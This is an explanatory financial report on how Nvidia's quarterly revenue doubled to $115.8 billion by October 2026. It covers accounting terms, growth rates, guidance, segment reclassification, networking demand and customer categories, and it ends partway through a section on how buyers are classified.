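# Nvidia's revenue doubling in the year to November 2026

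## Nvidia's business and how to read its quarterly results

Nvidia is an American company that designs processors for artificial intelligence and sells more of them than any other firm. On 17 November 2026 it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months ended 25 October 2026, its third quarter of fiscal 2027. That was slightly more than double the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. Most of the revenue comes from companies equipping data centers for AI, so Nvidia's quarterly results are one of the earliest public signs of how fast those data centers are being built. Understanding the results requires some knowledge of a few accounting terms and of Nvidia's fiscal year, which runs almost a year ahead of the calendar year.

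### What Nvidia sells, and who makes it

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processor, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, but the same kind of arithmetic is used to train and run AI models. Nvidia also sells networking equipment: the switches, adapters and cables that let thousands of GPUs work on one job. It increasingly sells the two together as a complete rack, a computer the size of a tall cabinet. Its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, along with their memory and network links.

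Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips and racks brought in most of its sales over the year to October 2026. Its successor, Vera Rubin, pairs a new GPU (Rubin) with an Nvidia-designed central processor (Vera). Vera Rubin began shipping in the quarter to October 2026 and earned $20 billion of revenue in that quarter, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

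Nvidia's buyers are mostly cloud companies. Vera Rubin racks were already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, and at CoreWeave and Nebius, two newer companies that rent out AI computing capacity. Some of the heaviest users, such as the AI developer Anthropic, get Nvidia capacity through cloud providers, so Nvidia records the sales as sales to those providers. Data centers account for about 93% of revenue, and PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars make up the rest.

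Nvidia owns no chip factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced processors, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the systems. Before assembly, less familiar firms package and test the chips and make the boards they sit on. Nvidia named six of these firms, including Amkor, Ibiden and Unimicron, in its November 2026 release as partners in plans to expand capacity. Because of this arrangement, other companies bear most of the cost of building factories, and Nvidia's largest expense is what it pays its suppliers.

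### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2027 therefore began on 26 January 2026, and nearly all of it falls in calendar 2026.

| Quarter to | Nvidia's name for it | Last day | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Third quarter, fiscal 2026 | 26 October 2025 | 13 |
| January 2026 | Fourth quarter, fiscal 2026 | 25 January 2026 | 13 |
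| April 2026 | First quarter, fiscal 2027 | 26 April 2026 | 13 |
| July 2026 | Second quarter, fiscal 2027 | 26 July 2026 | 13 |
| October 2026 | Third quarter, fiscal 2027 | 25 October 2026 | 13 |
| January 2027 | Fourth quarter, fiscal 2027 | 31 January 2027 | 14 |

Nvidia's labels for its quarters are easy to confuse, even for the trade press. *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), on the technology site TechPowerUp, reprints the company's November 2026 release under a new headline that gives the wrong year. Nvidia uses "Q3 2026" for the quarter to October 2025, which it discusses in *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Anyone searching for "Q3 2026" will find two sets of results a year apart, the later one twice the size of the earlier.

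Nvidia's quarter to January 2027 has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. A 52-week year is a day or two shorter than a calendar year, so Nvidia adds a week every few years to catch up. The extra week makes the quarter about 8% longer than the one before, which affects any comparison between them.

### Down the income statement

An income statement starts with everything a company sold and takes off one kind of cost at a time. Revenue, the top line, is the value of the goods and services that the company delivered to customers in the period. Orders for later delivery do not count. A rack does count once the customer has taken control of it, even if nobody has yet switched it on. (TechPowerUp's headline contains a second slip here, since "earnings" means profit and $115.8 billion was revenue.)

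Cost of revenue is the direct cost of the goods sold, which for Nvidia is largely payments to the contractors who make its chips, memory and systems. Gross profit is revenue minus cost of revenue, and gross margin is gross profit as a percentage of revenue. Operating expenses are the costs of running the company regardless of how much it ships that quarter, such as research and development (including engineers' pay), sales staff and administration. In the quarter to October 2025, research and development accounted for $4.7 billion of the $5.8 billion in operating expenses, according to the income statement in Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025). Operating income, the profit from the business itself, is gross profit minus operating expenses. Net income is operating income adjusted for interest, gains or losses on investments, and tax.

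The summary table in Nvidia's press release omits two of these lines, cost of revenue and gross profit in dollars. A reader can recover both by working upward from operating income:

gross profit = operating income + operating expenses = $77.5 billion + $9.2 billion = $86.7 billion

cost of revenue = revenue − gross profit = $115.8 billion − $86.7 billion = $29.1 billion

The method gives the exact gross profit for the year-earlier quarter, for which Nvidia published every line to the nearest million. Operating income of $36,010 million plus operating expenses of $5,839 million equals the reported gross profit of $41,849 million. For October 2026, the rounded figures give a gross margin of 74.9% against the published 74.8%, a difference due only to rounding.

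| $ billion | Quarter to October 2026 | Quarter to October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 115.8 | 57.0 | +103% |
| Cost of revenue | 29.1 (derived) | 15.2 | +92% |
| Gross profit | 86.7 (derived) | 41.8 | +107% |
| Operating expenses | 9.2 | 5.8 | +57% |
| Operating income | 77.5 | 36.0 | +115% |
| Net income | 65.3 | 31.9 | +105% |

Nvidia spent about $25 of every $100 of sales in the quarter to October 2026 on making its goods and $8 on running the company, which left $67 of operating income, up from $63 a year earlier. Gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points, which explains a little over a third of the improvement. The rest came from operating expenses, which grew by more than half in dollars but fell from 10.2% of revenue to 7.9%. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, describes this as operating leverage, meaning that sales grew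 faster than the cost of running the company, so a larger share of each sale became profit.

Net income was $12.2 billion lower than operating income, and nearly all of the difference was presumably tax. Nvidia expects a tax rate of 16% to 18% for the full year. Taxing operating income alone at 17% would have left $64.3 billion, within about $1 billion of actual net income, so investment gains cannot have added much that quarter, though they had added a lot in the previous two.

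### Growth rates, guidance and adjusted figures

Year-on-year growth compares a quarter's revenue with that of the same quarter a year earlier. For the October 2026 quarter, it was (115.844 − 57.006) ÷ 57.006, or 103%. Sequential growth compares a quarter's revenue with that of the previous quarter. For the same quarter, it was (115.844 − 96.221) ÷ 96.221, or 20%. The two percentages represent much the same pace, because growth of 20% a quarter compounds to 107% over four quarters.

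Nvidia's guidance, its published forecast, is for revenue of $130.0 billion in the quarter to January 2027, plus or minus 3%, or between $126.1 billion and $133.9 billion. Nvidia assumes no sales of data center processors to China. The midpoint is 12% above revenue in the quarter to October 2026, but the January quarter is a week longer. Revenue per week would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

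Guidance usually includes enough figures to build a rough income statement. Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 71% to 72% and operating expenses of about $11.0 billion. At the midpoints, the forecast implies gross profit of $93 billion and operating income of about $82 billion, or $5.9 billion a week, compared with $6.0 billion in the quarter just ended. Weekly sales would rise, but the lower gross margin would slightly reduce weekly operating income.

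Nvidia publishes most of its profit figures in two versions, GAAP and non-GAAP. GAAP stands for generally accepted accounting principles, the US rules that every listed American company has to follow. For the non-GAAP figures, Nvidia removes items that it considers unhelpful for judging the business. Revenue is the same in both versions, so the doubling does not depend on which one is used, but profit can differ greatly. For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia reported GAAP net income of $59.7 billion and non-GAAP net income of $54.0 billion. Operating income was nearly the same in both versions ($63.7 billion and $64.0 billion), so the gap arose further down the income statement, where the GAAP figure includes gains on Nvidia's shareholdings in other companies and the non-GAAP figure excludes them. GAAP net income grew 2% from the previous quarter, while non-GAAP net income grew 18%.

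Those gains also explain why GAAP net income rose only 9% from the previous quarter in October 2026, although operating income rose 22%. Net income grew more slowly because income from sources other than chip sales had raised the July figure, not because the business had weakened. By October the two measures of profit per share had nearly converged, at $2.70 and $2.68.

Nvidia pays its staff partly in shares, which GAAP treats as an expense. The company used to leave that expense out of its adjusted (non-GAAP) results but now includes it, and it has recalculated earlier quarters to match. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* put non-GAAP operating income for the quarter to July 2025 at $30.2 billion, while the release for the quarter to July 2026 gives $28.5 billion for the same period. Non-GAAP operating income grew 124% over that year from the recalculated figure,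 compared with 112% from the one first published. The recalculated figure is the right base because it counts share pay as an expense, as the 2026 figure does. Anyone assembling a series from old press releases could easily mix the two methods without noticing, so GAAP figures are safer for comparisons over time.

### The documents, and what an auditor has checked

Nvidia publishes its results in several documents on the same afternoon. The press release has the summary tables, the guidance and a long list of product announcements. A written commentary from the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gives more detail on the numbers and includes the reconciliation of GAAP and non-GAAP figures. The earnings call follows, with prepared remarks and then questions. Anyone can listen, but only financial analysts and institutional investors can ask questions (Nvidia, 2025). Much of what the public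 knows about supply, pricing and customers comes from the spoken answers of executives, who have an interest in how the company looks.

No auditor gives an opinion on any of these three, and they also carry less legal weight than a full report. Nvidia sends the release and the commentary to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with a short form, and Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) states that the company "furnished" them and did not "file" them. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act lets investors sue over misleading statements they relied on in filed documents, but not in furnished ones. The general law against securities fraud covers both.

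The formal quarterly report is the Form 10-Q, which contains complete financial statements, notes and a discussion of risks. Nvidia marks the statements "unaudited". SEC rules require an outside accountant to review them before filing. The accountant questions management and looks for figures that seem out of line, but does not test the underlying records as in an audit. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) audits Nvidia once a year, for the annual report, or Form 10-K. It gives an opinion on the financial statements and, because of Nvidia's size, another on the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud before they reach the accounts.

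Nvidia normally files its 10-Q on results day, but it did not do so in November 2026. On 4 December it told the SEC that it would miss the deadline because it had found "material weaknesses" in its controls (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). The term means flaws serious enough that a significant error could get into the accounts without anyone catching it in time. The company planned to file within the five-day extension that the rules allow. It also withdrew its earlier assurances about its controls and said investors should no longer rely on PwC's opinion on them for the year to January 2026.

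PwC did not withdraw its other opinion, on that year's financial statements. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reports that Nvidia said the weaknesses had caused no misstatement in the accounts it had already issued. The earlier of the two revenue figures behind the doubling, $57.0 billion, therefore falls within a year whose accounts PwC has audited. As of 5 December 2026, the later figure, $115.8 billion, had appeared only in documents that don't require an auditor's review. The first full audit to cover it will be for the year ending 31 January 2027.

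## How quarterly revenue rose from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion

Nvidia's revenue doubled through four quarterly rises, each between 18% and just over 20%. All five quarters had 13 weeks, so none of the growth comes from a longer period.

| Quarter to ($ billion) | Revenue | Added since the previous quarter | Sequential growth | Operating income | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 10.3 | 22.0% | 36.0 | 31.9 |
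| January 2026 | 68.1 | 11.1 | 19.5% | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 13.5 | 19.8% | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 14.6 | 17.9% | 63.7 | 59.7 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 19.6 | 20.4% | 77.5 | 65.3 |

### How four rises compound

Each rise applies to a larger base than the one before, so the four multiply:

1.195 × 1.198 × 1.179 × 1.204 = 2.03

The four quarterly growth rates add up to only 78%. The other 25 percentage points of the year's growth came from compounding. Revenue rose 19.5% in the January quarter, adding $11.1 billion. In the October 2026 quarter it rose 20.4%, adding $19.6 billion because it started from $96.2 billion.

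Constant growth of 19.4% a quarter would also have taken revenue from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion in four quarters. At that rate, revenue doubles in a little under 12 months. Small changes in the quarterly rate make a large difference over a year. Four quarters of 18% growth would have raised revenue by 94%, compared with 107% at 20%.

### What Nvidia's executives said drove the growth

Nvidia's executives attributed the growth to demand, though their emphasis changed from quarter to quarter. In its release for the October 2025 quarter, Nvidia (2025) quoted Jensen Huang, its founder and then chief executive, as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out" and that customers wanted more computing power both to train AI models and to run them. In its commentary for the January 2026 quarter, Nvidia credited the general shift to AI computing and also cited networking, where revenue rose 34% from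 the previous quarter as the company sold more of the links that join GPUs inside Blackwell racks.

Huang said of the April quarter that "Agentic AI has arrived," referring to AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (Nvidia, 2026). In July he stressed the number of buyers, saying in the Nvidia release that a single AI lab had been driving the build-out a year earlier and that several were now expanding at once. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned, credited the October 2026 results mostly to Vera Rubin, which the release reprinted by TechPowerUp describes as the fastest product ramp in the company's history.

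These explanations come from the seller, and most don't include numbers. The one about Vera Rubin is the easiest to check. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion that quarter, slightly more than the $19.6 billion increase in total revenue, so Nvidia's revenue from everything else was roughly flat. That doesn't prove the new racks caused the increase, since some customers presumably bought them instead of Blackwell.

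### Results against guidance and forecasts

Nvidia beat its revenue guidance in all five quarters, by 5% to 7%. It had forecast $54 billion for the October 2025 quarter, according to Zacks' *NVIDIA Stock Soars 6% as Q3 Earnings and Revenues Crush Estimates*. For the next four quarters it forecast $65 billion, $78 billion, $91 billion and $108 billion, each plus or minus 2%, and revenue exceeded the top of the range each time.

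Analysts at banks and research firms publish their own forecasts, which data companies average. Fortune (2026) reported an average forecast of $92.2 billion for the July 2026 quarter, and Oreskovic (2026) reported $109 billion for the October 2026 quarter in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*. Zacks' *NVIDIA Q4 Earnings Crush Estimates, Revenues Increase 73% Y/Y* put revenue for the January quarter 3.9% above the average forecast, which implies a forecast of about $65.6 billion.

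| Quarter to ($ billion) | Nvidia's guidance | Analysts' average, where available | Revenue | Above guidance | Above analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 54.0 | – | 57.0 | 5.6% | – |
| January 2026 | 65.0 | 65.6 (derived) | 68.1 | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| April 2026 | 78.0 | – | 81.6 | 4.6% | – |
| July 2026 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| October 2026 | 108.0 | 109 | 115.8 | 7.3% | 6.3% |

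Analysts' average forecasts were only about 1% higher than Nvidia's guidance, although Nvidia had been beating that guidance by about 5%. Investors seem to have expected more than the analysts' averages. Fortune reports that Nvidia's shares slipped at first after the July results, even though revenue was $4 billion above the analysts' forecast.

The 5% gap between Nvidia's guidance and its actual revenue recurred every quarter, so it compounded. The guidance implied sequential growth of 14%, 14%, 11% and 12%. At those rates, revenue would have risen from $57.0 billion to about $93 billion, an increase of 63% instead of 103%.

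### Why a company short of supply keeps beating its guidance

Nvidia has mostly had too little stock to meet demand. In November 2025 Huang claimed that demand for the newest chips was outstripping supply, according to Bank of Scotland's *Nvidia ‘delivered the goods and then some’ in bullish Q3 earnings*. Three months later Nvidia warned that tight supply would limit its sales of gaming products as well.

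Nvidia's inventory fits that account. At the end of October 2025 the company held $19.8 billion of inventory, or about 119 days of its cost of revenue. By the end of July 2026 inventory had grown to $31.6 billion, which was still about 119 days' worth. Unsold stock was therefore not piling up relative to sales, though this is only rough evidence because inventory includes components and half-built systems as well as finished ones.

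When supply is the limit, revenue depends on how many systems contractors finish and customers accept before the quarter ends. For example, if suppliers plan to deliver 1,000 racks, Nvidia might base its guidance on 950 to allow for delays. If all 1,000 arrive on time, waiting customers take them and revenue beats guidance by about 5%, even without a change in demand.

Nvidia also publishes its guidance late. It gave its forecast for the October 2026 quarter on 26 August, when about a third of the quarter had passed, so it knew roughly what it had shipped in the first month. It also has good reason to forecast cautiously, because guidance that is too low doesn't lead to a miss. Bank of Scotland wrote that before the November 2025 results, investors worried that even a slight miss could set off a wider sell-off in AI shares.

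Beating guidance therefore shows that Nvidia delivered more than it had been willing to promise, but it is much weaker evidence about demand. While supply is short, demand could weaken for some time before revenue fell. If customers want 1,500 racks and only 1,000 exist, Nvidia sells 1,000. If customers then cut their plans to 1,200, Nvidia still sells 1,000, and the waiting list shrinks from 500 racks to 200.

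Revenue exceeded guidance by the widest margin, 7.3%, in October 2026. Suppliers may have delivered the first Vera Rubin systems faster than Nvidia had planned, or Nvidia may have left extra room for delays because the product was new, but the revenue figures alone don't show which.

Nvidia's supply commitments are a better guide to how much it expects to sell. They rose from $50.3 billion at the end of October 2025 to $95.2 billion three months later, according to Fortune (2026). In the latest quarter they rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. If Nvidia counted them the same way throughout, they grew over the year from about three times a quarter's cost of revenue to more than 13 times. Commitments that large make sense only if Nvidia expects sales to keep growing,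 and they leave it with large bills if its customers cut back.

### Revenue beside profit

Operating income rose 115% over the year, somewhat faster than revenue. Operating income's share of revenue never changed by more than two percentage points from one quarter to the next, so the two measures show similar growth.

Net income rose 105%, even closer to the 103% rise in revenue, but the match is a coincidence. Revenue grew 43% over the first two quarters after October 2025 and 42% over the next two, while net income grew 83% and then 12%.

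The difference comes mainly from Nvidia's shareholdings in other companies. Under GAAP, a company generally counts a rise in the value of such shares as income, even if it sells none, and a fall as a loss. It values shares in listed companies at the market price. Shares in private companies have no daily price, so their recorded value often changes in jumps, for example when a new funding round sets a higher price. Nvidia's gains were $1.4 billion in the October 2025 quarter and $5.5 billion in the January quarter, the latter partly from its stake in the chipmaker Intel. They reached $15.9 billion in the April quarter and fell to $7.8 billion in the July quarter.

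| $ billion | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 53.5 | 63.7 | +10.2 |
| Other income, mostly gains on shareholdings | 16.4 | 7.8 | −8.6 |
| Tax | −11.6 | −11.8 | −0.2 |
| Net income | 58.3 | 59.7 | +1.4 |

In the April quarter, Nvidia's net income was higher than its operating income, even after tax, because of large investment gains. Non-GAAP net income, which excludes those gains, was $12.8 billion lower, so more than a fifth of GAAP net income came from outside the business.

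In the July quarter, Nvidia's operating income grew by $10.2 billion, but smaller gains on the shares it held cancelled most of that improvement. Net income alone therefore gives a misleading picture of growth. It rose 36% from the previous quarter in April and only 2% in July, while sales grew 20% and 18%.

These swings could get bigger because the value of Nvidia's shareholdings and similar investments rose from $35.1 billion at the end of January 2026 to $93.9 billion at the end of July. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on new stakes in those six months, and rising values added $23.7 billion. A 10% change in the July total would add or remove $9.4 billion of income before tax, about an eighth of operating income for the October 2026 quarter.

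Operating income is also a limited check on revenue, because Nvidia records both at delivery, before the cash arrives. In the July quarter, revenue rose 18%, but cash from operations fell to $24.1 billion from $50.3 billion in the April quarter. Over the same three months, the amount customers owed Nvidia rose from $40.7 billion to $63.1 billion, or about 60 days of sales, up from 45 days in April and 51 in January. Deliveries concentrated near the end of the quarter or longer payment terms could cause such an increase.

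## Data center sales and everything else

Data center sales accounted for about 96% of the year's increase in Nvidia's revenue. They rose 110% from a year earlier to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Sales in Edge Computing, Nvidia's category for everything else, rose 42% to $8.2 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

| $ billion | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 | Increase | Growth | Share of the increase |
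|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 51.2 | 107.6 | 56.4 | 110% | 96% |
| Everything else | 5.8 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 42% | 4% |
| Total | 57.0 | 115.8 | 58.8 | 103% | 100% |

Data Center accounted for 96% of the increase in Nvidia's revenue (56.4 ÷ 58.8). Edge Computing grew 42%, but this had little effect on the total, which would still have risen 99% without that growth.

### How the categories changed in May 2026

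Until May 2026 Nvidia divided its revenue among five markets. It then kept Data Center and merged the other four into Edge Computing.

| Old category | Main products | Revenue, quarter to October 2025 ($ billion) | Category now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | Processors, networking and complete systems | 51.22 | Data Center |
| Gaming | Graphics cards for PCs, chips for game consoles | 4.27 | Edge Computing |
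| Professional Visualization | Graphics hardware for designers and engineers | 0.76 | Edge Computing |
| Automotive | Computers for cars | 0.59 | Edge Computing |
| OEM and Other | Parts for other manufacturers' products, and the remainder | 0.17 | Edge Computing |

In computing, the "edge" is wherever a device processes data close to its user instead of sending it to a distant data center. Nvidia defines the new category as devices for "agentic and physical AI", and lists PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and AI-RAN base stations (mobile-network equipment that also runs AI). The category is less new than this definition suggests, because it merges four earlier ones, and gaming accounted for 74% of their combined revenue in October 2025.

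Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA moves gaming revenue into new Edge Computing segment* points out that the merger makes sales of GeForce graphics cards harder to follow, and Wccftech notes that Nvidia's rival AMD still reports gaming separately. Gaming revenue could now fall without showing in Nvidia's reported figures. For example, if the three smaller old categories had tripled over the year, from $1.5 billion to $4.6 billion, gaming would have shrunk by 15%, to $3.6 billion, and Edge Computing would still have grown 42%.

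Nvidia also changed how it divides Data Center revenue. It used to split the revenue by product, into computing and networking. It now splits it by customer, into Hyperscale (the largest cloud and internet companies) and ACIE (all other data center customers), so the old categories don't correspond to the new ones.

Nvidia doesn't seem to have moved any significant revenue between Data Center and the rest when it changed its categories, which would have spoiled comparisons over time. The four old categories add up to $5.79 billion for the October 2025 quarter. Edge Computing's $8.2 billion is 42% more than that, which matches the growth rate Nvidia published. If Nvidia had moved even $0.5 billion of the older Data Center revenue into Edge Computing, the starting figure would have been $6.3 billion and the growth only 30%. The July quarter's figures match in the same way. Within Data Center,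 Nvidia must have re-sorted older sales by customer, because it publishes year-on-year growth for ACIE, a category that did not exist a year ago.

Nvidia also reports revenue by segment, a split that is easy to mistake for the one by market. US accounting rules require large companies to report segments based on how management runs the business. Nvidia's segments in October 2025 were Compute & Networking, with $50.9 billion, and Graphics, with $6.1 billion. These totals are close to those for Data Center and everything else, but Graphics was $0.3 billion larger than the four non-data-center markets combined. Nvidia therefore counted some sales as Data Center by market and as Graphics by segment.

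### Computing and networking

Data Center revenue consists of computing and networking. Computing is the larger part and covers processors and the systems built around them. Most computing revenue presumably comes from GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its Grace central processor brought in a little over $5 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, less than 2% of Data Center revenue over that time.

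| Quarter to ($ billion) | Data Center | Computing, where available | Networking, where available | Networking's share of Data Center | Edge Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 51.2 | 43.0 | 8.2 | 16% | 5.8 |
| January 2026 | 62.3 (derived) | 51.3 (derived) | 11.0 (derived) | 18% | 5.8 (derived) |
| April 2026 | 75.2 | 60.4 | 14.8 | 20% | 6.4 |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | 71.5 (derived) | 17.5 (derived) | 20% | 7.2 |
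| October 2026 | 107.6 | – | – | – | 8.2 |

The derived figures come from growth rates Nvidia published. For example, Edge Computing revenue of $6.4 billion in the April quarter was 10% higher than in the January quarter. That puts January's Edge Computing revenue at about $5.8 billion and leaves $62.3 billion for Data Center in that quarter. For the July quarter, Colette Kress said on the call that networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter, so it was about $17.5 billion.

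Networking revenue rose 113% in the nine months from October 2025 to July 2026, while computing revenue rose 66%. Computing still added more revenue, $28.5 billion against $9.3 billion, so networking accounted for about a quarter of Data Center's growth.

The gap looks much wider in the year-on-year rates. In April 2026 networking revenue was up 199% and computing revenue 77%. By July the rates were about 141% and 111%, even though revenue from each had grown 18% since April. The rates moved closer because the year-earlier base for networking had jumped from about $5.0 billion in April 2025 to $7.3 billion in July, while the base for computing had stayed at about $34 billion.

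Networking revenue has also grown unevenly. In the quarter ending October 2025, it rose only 13% from the previous quarter, while computing rose 27%. Nvidia partly blamed shipment timing and available supply. Networking then rose 34% in the January quarter, probably in part because deliveries delayed from the previous quarter arrived. Over those two quarters, computing grew about 52% and networking about 51%. Most of networking's lead over computing since October 2025 comes from the April 2026 quarter, when networking rose 35% and computing rose 18%.

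Nvidia's revenue in the October 2026 quarter beat its guidance of $108 billion by $7.8 billion. In August, Kress had expected Vera Rubin to bring in about 20% of that quarter's Data Center revenue. The guidance implied roughly $100 billion for Data Center, and so about $20 billion for Vera Rubin, which is what Nvidia sold. These are round numbers, but they suggest that most of the extra revenue came from Blackwell and other products rather than from a faster start for Vera Rubin.

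### Why bigger systems need more networking

The largest AI models do not fit in the memory of one GPU, so engineers spread each model across many. Each GPU does part of the calculation, then exchanges results with the others before the next step. If the links between them are slow, expensive GPUs sit idle waiting for data. Customers therefore have a reason to spend more on faster links to get more work out of their GPUs.

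Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs inside a rack so closely that software can treat them almost as one large processor. To connect racks to each other, Nvidia sells equipment for InfiniBand, a type of network developed for supercomputers, and for Ethernet, the standard in most offices and data centers. Its Ethernet equipment for AI is called Spectrum-X.

Blackwell greatly increased the amount of NVLink equipment in each system. With Hopper, the previous generation, Nvidia mainly sold boards of eight GPUs that other companies built into servers. A Blackwell rack connects 72 GPUs through NVLink, which requires separate switches and a lot of cabling. Networking revenue in October 2025 was 162% higher than a year earlier, and Nvidia attributed the increase to the introduction and growth of NVLink in its Blackwell racks.

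Some of that growth reflects a change in what Nvidia sells. A customer who replaces eight-GPU servers with a complete rack buys NVLink switches as part of the product, without deciding to build a larger network. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* argues that supplying all of this equipment together gives Nvidia an advantage, because it improves performance and shortens installation time.

Connecting racks takes more equipment per machine as the installation grows. A switch with 64 ports, or sockets, can connect 64 machines directly. To connect more machines at full speed, engineers add a second layer of switches that links the first-layer switches together. Half the ports on each first-layer switch then connect to machines and half to the second layer.

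| Layers of switches | Most machines connected at full speed | Switch ports per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 3 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 5 |

In this example, an installation that grows 30-fold, from 2,000 machines to 60,000, needs about 50 times as many switch ports. Real networks vary, and many operators save money by accepting slower connections between distant parts of the building. Larger installations also have longer cables, and over longer distances optical fiber replaces copper and needs extra parts to turn electrical signals into light. Nvidia made agreements with the optics companies Coherent, Corning and Lumentum in the quarter to April 2026.

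Revenue from Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet line, grew 2.6-fold over the year to July 2026, while total networking revenue grew about 2.4-fold. Combined revenue from Nvidia's other networking products, including NVLink and InfiniBand, must therefore have grown almost as fast.

### What moved Edge Computing

Edge Computing's revenue barely changed between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose 10%, 13% and 14% in the next three quarters, more slowly than Data Center's in each.

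Sales trends varied by product. For the April quarter, Nvidia credited "robust Blackwell workstation demand" and said high prices for memory and complete systems had slowed consumer PC sales, according to Wccftech. A workstation is a powerful desktop computer for professional work such as engineering, film effects or developing AI. Most buyers are businesses, which can often justify a higher price more easily than people buying a PC for games.

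Expensive memory hurts PC sales by raising the cost of both graphics cards, which carry their own memory, and the rest of the computer. Customers who put off buying a new computer also put off buying the Nvidia chip inside it. On the August call, Kress attributed the memory shortage largely to the building of AI data centers, so Nvidia's main business is hurting its smaller PC business.

Shop prices show how tight the market for graphics cards became. PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI* reported in the spring that the RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, was selling for over $4,000, about twice its launch price. Nvidia doesn't necessarily receive the difference, since other companies make most of the cards and shops set their own prices.

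Edge Computing's year-over-year growth then rose from 27% in the July 2026 quarter to 42% in the October quarter. The old categories brought in almost the same amount in both quarters of 2025 ($5.6 billion and $5.8 billion), so weak year-earlier figures can't explain the change. Holiday stocking is not a convincing explanation either, because in the October 2025 quarter gaming revenue fell 1% from the previous quarter and the four categories together rose less than 3%.

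New products may have helped. In its July results Nvidia announced RTX Spark, a chip for Windows PCs, and DGX Station for Windows, a deskside computer for developing and running AI agents. But an announcement is weak evidence of sales, and workstation sales were already strong before either product appeared.

### AI outside the data center, and other hard cases

Nvidia's Edge Computing category includes some AI computers. One is DGX Station, which a programmer can use to run an AI model that would otherwise run on rented data center GPUs. Nvidia similarly counted DGX Spark, an earlier and smaller AI computer, under Professional Visualization in October 2025.

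Nvidia seems to sort products into Data Center or Edge Computing by where they are meant to run. It lists workstations under Edge Computing and the RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition, a graphics processor for servers, under Data Center. GeForce Now, which lets people play games on Nvidia's computers over the internet, is an exception. It runs in data centers, but PCGamesN reports that its revenue counts as Edge Computing.

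Nvidia's sales to carmakers fall into both categories. Computers inside cars count as Edge Computing, while machines that carmakers install in their own buildings, for example to train driving software, count as Data Center. Kress said that systems on the premises of automotive companies had brought in $8 billion over 12 months, whereas the old Automotive category brought in $0.6 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025, or about $2.4 billion a year at that rate. Kress also counted "edge" data centers as part of ACIE, which puts them in Data Center rather than Edge Computing.

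These cases barely change the explanation for the doubling, because Edge Computing is so small. Even if desktop AI computers had produced all $2.4 billion of the segment's growth, counting them as data center sales would only raise the data center share of the increase from 96% to 100%.

Treating all Data Center revenue as AI revenue could cause a larger error in the opposite direction, because the segment includes equipment for scientific simulation and other work besides AI. Blackwood notes that Nvidia also does not report separate revenue figures for training AI models and running them. Data Center revenue is therefore a good measure of how much equipment Nvidia delivered to data centers, but a rougher guide to how customers use that equipment.

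## Who buys Nvidia's data center systems

Hyperscale customers, the large cloud and internet companies, buy more than half of Nvidia's data center equipment, but ACIE customers (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise) accounted for most of the past year's growth. In the quarter to October 2026, Hyperscale revenue was $60.1 billion, while ACIE revenue rose 195% from a year earlier to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

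### What counts as Hyperscale and what as ACIE

In its release for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) defined Hyperscale as revenue from "the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies". A public cloud, such as Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, rents computers to anyone who pays. Meta presumably counts as a consumer internet company, because it runs its data centers mainly for its own services. Nvidia described ACIE more loosely, as AI data centers "across industries and countries".

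The release has no list of companies. It also has no rule for cases where one company owns the machines and another uses them, which are common because AI developers rent much of their computing capacity. The definitions mostly describe companies that run data centers, which suggests that Nvidia sorts revenue by who owns the machines. On that reading, the hard cases come out like this:

| Who uses the machines | Who owns them | Likely category |
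|---|---|---|
| AI developer renting from a public cloud | The public cloud | Hyperscale |
| AI developer renting from a neocloud | The neocloud | ACIE |
| Large cloud company renting from a neocloud | The neocloud | ACIE |
| Government with its own AI data center | The government or a local operator | ACIE |
| Government agency renting from a public cloud | The public cloud | Hyperscale |

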